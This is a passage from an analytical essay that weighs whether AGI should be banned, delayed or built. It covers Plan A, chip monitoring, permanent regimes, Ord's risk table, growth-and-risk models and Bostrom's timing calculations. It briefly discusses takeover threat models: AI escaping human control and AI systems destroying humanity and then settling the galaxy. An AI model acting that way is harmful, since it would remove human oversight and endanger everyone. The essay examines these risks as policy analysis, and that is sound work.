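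Such AI would be AGI even by the strict definition, so Plan A does not describe a world without it. In the scenario, world output grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy.

Aguirre would also allow AGI eventually, if later generations learned to control it and decided together that they wanted it. The main difference is that Plan A includes a date for superintelligence, while Aguirre's ban would last until people chose to lift it.

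The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. An open-ended ban on AGI is presumably less likely, because governments would have to give up more. Plan A also describes a stricter shutdown, called Plan S, which Kokotajlo says might be better than the main plan. One commenter preferred heavy restrictions on the chip supply, and thought these alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

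### Monitoring, power and lost growth

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to critics who say that tracking chips would lead to a global surveillance state. He compares the rules with those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections but haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. He notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly began requiring AI chipmakers to check who their customers are. Ordinary laptops and phones would be exempt, because training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, linked together.

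This is a good reply for a ban that lasts ten or twenty years, but it becomes weaker as training gets cheaper. Alexander expects the total computing power of consumer devices to double by the mid-2030s, and says governments might then have to tax the devices or require chips that can't train AI. For a ban lasting centuries, inspectors might have to monitor small computers everywhere, which is much closer to what the critics fear.

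A second worry is that a ban would concentrate power. Plan A would bar companies from training new models for public download after 2030, so people would depend on the companies and governments that run the permitted ones. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their research, and predicts about ten competitive developers in three to six countries by 2035. Alexander is less confident, because a government could ban downloadable models without requiring companies to publish.

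Supporters also argue that AGI would concentrate power far more than a ban would, because whoever controlled it could replace workers, officials and soldiers. Aguirre adds that governments could spread the benefits of tool AI through public ownership and through AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. Both points are reasonable, but a ban on AGI would not by itself create the protections Aguirre describes, which would need separate laws.

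Aguirre's plan would give up much more growth than Plan A. Plan A's supporters can promise rapid growth because they expect to build AGI. Without AGI, output in 2045 might be about 40 percent lower, based on the median runs of Sytsma's two worlds. Aguirre replies that people who wait can still get the benefits later, whereas a disaster can't be undone. But people who died during the ban would never get those benefits, and if the ban never ended, no one would.

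### Could a regime last for ever without AGI?

Some people want to avoid AGI because it could keep a government or an ideology in power forever. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made this argument in detail in 2022. Regimes have ended because rulers died, subordinates disobeyed, beliefs changed or rivals grew stronger. AGI could remove all these causes. A ruler could leave power to software that never ages and whose goals can be checked against stored copies. AI police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and a regime that got far enough ahead could prevent any rival from catching up.

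Kokotajlo worries that even before this point, governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer needed. Under Plan A, AI that people have judged trustworthy would have the final say over nuclear weapons and coups after 2040. If people had judged wrongly, they might be unable to take that power back.

Without AGI, a dictator depends on people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants, but the government fell after its forces let the crowds pass in 1989. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian system is particularly vulnerable when its leader dies. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and so did China after Mao.

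Tool AI weakens this protection, because software can already recognise faces and read millions of messages, so a ruler needs fewer loyal people. If a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If tool AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. It could far outlast any modern dictatorship, but it would not be permanent. Democracies would not be permanent either, and values could change for better or worse.

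The same argument applies to a permanent ban on AGI. If no institution lasts forever without AGI, the institution that enforces the ban won't either. With a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, a ban would have about a 50 percent chance of lasting 69 years, and anyone who wanted to build AGI after that would probably find it much cheaper than today. AGI would stay unbuilt only if every later generation made the same choice, or if one generation found a way to bind all the others.

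## Catastrophic risk, and whether never building AGI would be a loss

If nobody builds AGI, it can't destroy humanity, but nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and dangers nobody has thought of yet still could. People who want AGI soon often argue that it would protect us from these threats. Whether never building it would be a loss therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it.

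### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely various causes are to bring about an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to the online profile *Toby Ord*, he put the total risk at one in six, with AI as the largest single cause.

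| Cause | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as a permanent dictatorship | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |

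Excluding AI, the risks on the list have a combined probability of about 9 percent over a century. If it stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 40 percent chance of getting through the next ten centuries.

These inputs are very uncertain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". More than half of the 9 percent comes from the two vaguest rows, unforeseen dangers and other human-made ones. Without those rows, the risk is 3.6 percent a century, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics, and the chance of surviving ten centuries rises to 69 percent.

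The risks in both vague rows might also be smaller in a world without AGI. It would be much harder for a dictatorship to last forever, and new weapons would probably appear more slowly. But AGI might have helped to prevent pandemics.

The assumption that the risk stays constant matters even more than its starting level.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
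|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (roughly the natural risk alone) | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 3.6% | 69% | 2% |
| About 9% | 40% | 0.01% |
| About 9% at first, halving every century | 84% | 84% |

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given about four years after *The Precipice*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions are well below the worst of the standard projections, and scientists have narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the likely end of New START, which has since expired. A foundation that had provided about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn its funding. But Ord still knew of no scientific account of how a war fought with current arsenals could cause extinction.

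He reported mixed news on pandemics. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two, and better ventilation and genetic testing of wastewater could help contain the next outbreak. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for one, and laboratories continued to make viruses more dangerous to study them. Even without AGI, language models could also teach more people how to make a pathogen.

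Most of these changes hardly affect the 9 percent. Tripling the nuclear risk, for example, would raise the total by only 0.2 percentage points. The total depends mainly on the risks from biotechnology and from things nobody has invented yet.

### Why stopping at a dangerous level could be worse than growing

Some economists think growth will eventually make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner had written the first version of an influential model by late 2019. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the hazard rate, the chance per year that people cause an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time, then

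chance that a catastrophe never happens = e^(−X)

If the annual risk of catastrophe stays constant at any level above zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. People can survive indefinitely only if that risk falls towards zero quickly enough.

Some technologies create dangers and others remove them. If the yearly risk of catastrophe therefore depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If technology stopped at a dangerous level, people would face the same risk every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

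This doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. In the full model, people can choose to give up some consumption for safety:

hazard rate = c × A^a × x^b

Here A is the most that people could consume with existing technology, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest by paying for things like disease monitoring or by banning risky products. The constant c sets the overall level of danger. The exponent a measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to technology, and b measures how strongly it responds to safety efforts; b must be larger than a.

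Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles too. If they keep their consumption at its old level, x falls to one half and the hazard rate falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of its old value. Whether they do this depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the previous one. Rich people then care more about staying alive than about buying more, so they spend heavily on safety.

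The hazard rate therefore rises while people are fairly poor and falls once they are rich enough. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year, and it starts to fall about 25 years from now, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. If γ were 1 or less, the hazard rate would fall too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe would be eventually certain.

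Survival is possible even if growth gradually slows, but only within limits. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, survival in the example requires k to be greater than 5. For any γ up to 2, which covers many standard estimates, k must be greater than 1. In Charles Jones's model of research, k is only one third if the number of researchers is constant and ideas get harder to find at his estimated rate. If the population shrinks, technology stops improving. Together, the two models imply that a world that never builds AGI and has to rely on human researchers would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

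This result is worrying, but it concerns an infinite future and holds only if the hazard rate follows the equation. People could become safer without becoming richer, for instance if rival countries learned to trust each other or voters came to care more about their descendants.

A short delay would also do little harm. In the same example, jumping ahead by ten years would raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. If waiting ten years made AGI even a few percentage points less likely to destroy humanity, the wait would be worth it.

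### When slower growth is safer

Slower growth can be safer if the danger comes from inventing things, as when scientists run an experiment that might go badly wrong. In this version of the model, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power z. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly risk is multiplied by 2^z, but people get through the same experiments in half the time, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(z − 1). Speed makes no difference to the total risk if z is 1. Doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41 percent if z is 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent if z is 0.5. Stopping completely is safest, because people then never run the later experiments.

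Some of the danger comes from new inventions and some from existing ones. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), that rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

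Slowing down is also safer if protection improves with time whether or not the economy grows, or if people can hold back dangerous technologies while developing protective ones. The 2024 paper acknowledges both possibilities and warns that bad enough policy could reverse its conclusion. Rivalry between countries could cause such policy. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can lead governments to pay for dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are.

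Another commenter, on *Existential risk and economic growth*, imagines that growth stops for a thousand years and expects that the risk would fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. This argument has some merit, because much of Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics presumably concerns biotechnology that doesn't exist yet. But nuclear weapons would still exist, and existing biotechnology would keep getting cheaper and spreading to more people.

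The most important objection here is about AGI itself. In a discussion called *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubts that hurrying is wise if the danger has yet to peak and the peak is very high. Going without AGI would remove that peak, but it would also slow progress in most other fields. The model covers a general slowdown, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

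Whether never building AGI would hurt humanity's chance of survival depends on how risky AGI is, how much it would reduce other existential risks, and how those risks would change without it. Suppose that AGI carries a one-time risk but, if it goes well, ends all other existential risks. If the other risks would otherwise stay at 9 percent a century, humanity has a 40 percent chance of surviving a thousand years without AGI, and building it would improve those odds as long as its own risk was below 60 percent. If the other risks would halve every century without AGI, that threshold drops to 16 percent. If AGI did nothing about the other risks, any risk of its own would make survival less likely.

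### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

People hope for more than survival. In 2013 Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, reaching advanced technology but using it in a deeply flawed way, and reaching it but being ruined later. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature physically possible.

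If AGI is possible, a technologically mature civilisation would be able to build it. A world that never gained that ability would then count as permanently stagnant in Bostrom's sense, even if its people were richer and healthier than we are. But if AGI is impossible, it was never part of humanity's potential, and nobody has lost it. The reason AGI is never built therefore matters morally as well as practically, since a needless permanent ban could waste an opportunity.

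In a chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that populations will shrink, until the whole world innovates about as slowly as a small country such as Switzerland would on its own today. His main worry is that people could get stuck at a level of technology where they can make terrible weapons but can't yet defend themselves. He doesn't assume that stagnation would last forever, since a single culture that started growing again could end it.

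In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill treats an economic model as a guide to the very distant future, although Jones said his results were not a forecast. Small mistakes in such a model grow over time. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill neglects the benefits of educating much of the world to Swiss standards. The first objection is stronger, because in Jones's model more education would raise the final level of technology but not prevent the slowdown.

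### The argument that longtermists should worry

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry about extinction caused by AI. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should also worry about the opposite outcome. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Future people matter, and there could be vast numbers of them.
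2. Most of the possible value of the future depends on achievements such as settling other star systems.
3. These achievements are practically out of reach without advanced AI.
4. Without it, people would therefore stagnate on Earth, perhaps for 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a volcano killed them.
5. They would have achieved perhaps a billionth of what was possible, so the loss would be almost as great as if they had gone extinct this century.

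The last step follows from the others. If humanity could otherwise achieve half of its potential, extinction would lose that entire half, and stagnation would leave only a billionth of the total potential. The third and fourth steps are the weak ones.

A ban on AGI probably wouldn't make stagnation perpetual. Even if a ban had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. A collapse in the number of researchers could last much longer, though birth rates might recover. Stagnation is most likely to be permanent if AGI is impossible, but then not building it can't be the "serious moral failure" that the essay describes.

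The essay's figure of 100,000 years is also hard to reconcile with the estimates of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a study that puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, so people threatened only by nature would probably last much longer than 100,000 years. But at Ord's 9 percent a century, people would last only about 1,100 years on average. The danger that would cut their future short is human-made, and it is far from clear that only AGI could reduce it.

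The claim that AGI is necessary is too broad. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without AGI, though the essay suggests that even asteroid defense may take intelligence far beyond unassisted human ability. The claim is more plausible for interstellar settlement, which seems the hardest goal to reach with tool AI, but people with thousands of years to work on it might still succeed.

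If either claim is only probably true, we have to compare humanity's chances of a vast future with and without AGI. If the chance is 50 percent with AGI soon and 20 percent without it, for example, going without AGI would lose 60 percent of the expected value. That is an enormous loss, but clearly better than extinction. If waiting made AGI safer and people built it later, the chance might rise above 50 percent. The essay is right that a pause has its own risks, but it doesn't show that they are larger than the risks a pause avoids.

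### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, not those of distant generations. About 170,000 existing people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. They would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it would raise life expectancy as long as

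(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97%

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

This is a choice between now and never, but people could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk is p today and safety work reduces it at a rate of r a year. Let m₀ be people's yearly risk of death now, 2.5 percent, and m₁ their risk after a successful launch. The best delay in years is then

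(1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Each year of waiting means the deaths of about 2.5 percent of the people now alive, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk enough to make up for those deaths.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity as a whole. On this approach, the only downside of waiting a year is the chance of some other existential catastrophe during that year, about 0.09 percent on Ord's figures. The table compares the two risks, and its last column assumes that AGI would end all the other existential risks.

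| Risk from AI today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | None | About 20 years |
| 10% | 10% | None | 23 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | About 180 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | About 240 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 45 years |

People who care mainly about humanity's survival should be willing to wait far longer for AGI than people who want to live to see a cure for ageing. But waiting forever is not best in any of these cases. In Bostrom's model, it would be best only if the risk were extremely high and safety work hardly reduced it.

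In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay gets longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they would refuse an even chance of dying or doubling their remaining years. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, or if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

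Better medicine could justify a longer delay. If treatments found without AGI doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the nine-year delay in the table would become 15 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which people expect the rate of ageing to fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then make sense, because most people could expect to live that long.

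### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, belongs to the group whose interests the paper is about, but he disagrees with it about the danger and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

A critic in the discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The critic expected people to quote it as a reason to hurry, even though Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral perspective on its own, but that it could be one part of a more complex view. In his preface to the online version, he also stressed that other important factors would affect the best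 date.

The 97 percent figure shows why such caution is necessary. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years would pass his first test, because the average would be 56 years, but hardly anyone would accept it. A rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to make a gamble fair, especially when a few companies or governments take it on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

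His basic point, that waiting also harms people, still stands. A permanent ban would deny everyone now alive a possible cure for ageing. How many people that would harm depends on whether superintelligence would find such a cure, and how soon.

### Would a stable civilisation be a catastrophe?

The philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author reject the idea that humanity has to keep expanding. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of MacAskill, they call "stagnation" a loaded word. They argue that a society can still change in many ways without economic growth, and that trying to control nature has already damaged the climate and other systems people depend on.

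They also deny that more of a good thing is always better. Suppose 100 people each have 100 units of happiness, 10,000 in total. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people with one unit each would bring it to 30,000. Anyone who simply adds up happiness must prefer the second option, but Read and his co-author think most people would see that it doesn't make the world better.

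Humanity could have a very large future without leaving Earth, which is a serious objection to treating non-expansion as nearly as bad as extinction. If 10 billion people lived on Earth at any one time, each for 80 years, and faced only natural risks, more than 100 trillion people could still be born. That is over 900 times as many as have ever lived. They could have friends, music and science without settling other star systems. It seems odd to call this future a catastrophe just because a larger one was possible.

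But ending growth doesn't make a civilisation safe. At a risk of 9 percent a century, the same population would produce only about 140 billion more people, on average, before a catastrophe. Read and his co-author might answer that growth causes many of the dangers. That is reasonable for environmental damage but less convincing for engineered pandemics, since a society with a stable economy could still have laboratories and enemies. A steady state would be a good outcome only if people also found a way to reduce the risk and keep it low.

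Some people would also find stability less attractive than it sounds. If living standards stopped rising before poor countries caught up, billions of people would be left with much less than Europeans have now. Read and his co-author distrust conventional economic development, but a stable world would need some other way to deal with this inequality.

### People who would never exist

Even if trillions of future people never come to exist, that may not count as a loss. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, points out that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while most people of the far future are hypothetical. Many philosophers think that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. On this view, nobody is worse off if the galaxy stays empty, because the people who might have lived there never exist.

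Our choices also affect who is born. If AGI changed society, people would meet different partners and have different children. Someone born in 2200 in a world without AGI would probably never have existed in a world with it. If that person's life is worth living, it's hard to say that going without AGI harmed them. Plant therefore doubts that we can improve the lives of far-future people at all, since our choices mostly replace some possible people with others.

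MacAskill prefers something close to the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing overall. On this view, a world can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. This fits the common belief that it would be wrong to leave our descendants a ruined planet. But the total view also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, a conclusion many philosophers reject.

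The two views disagree about when the harm of not having AGI occurs. If only people now alive matter, nearly all of it falls within the next century or so, and AGI that arrives in 2200 would be hardly better for them than AGI that never arrives. On the total view, a century's delay is a very small loss compared with a future that could last millions of years, and only never building AGI would be a disaster. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on such a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make a catastrophe less likely.

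### Keeping the option open

People who are unsure which of these views is right have a reason to prefer delay. As Aguirre points out, a later generation could still build AGI, perhaps knowing much more about safety and ethics, but nobody can undo extinction. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone, seem to favour building it eventually, according to Bostrom.

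*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* distinguishes human extinction caused by AI from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. If that civilisation had value, extinction by AI would not be the end of everything that matters. However, nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would care about anything worthwhile, and their civilisation would be no comfort to the people they killed.

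The option to build AGI later could also disappear. Another catastrophe might come first (about a 9 percent chance per century, by Ord's figures), or a shrinking population might no longer have enough researchers. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing it. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors would then have the same reasons to wait.
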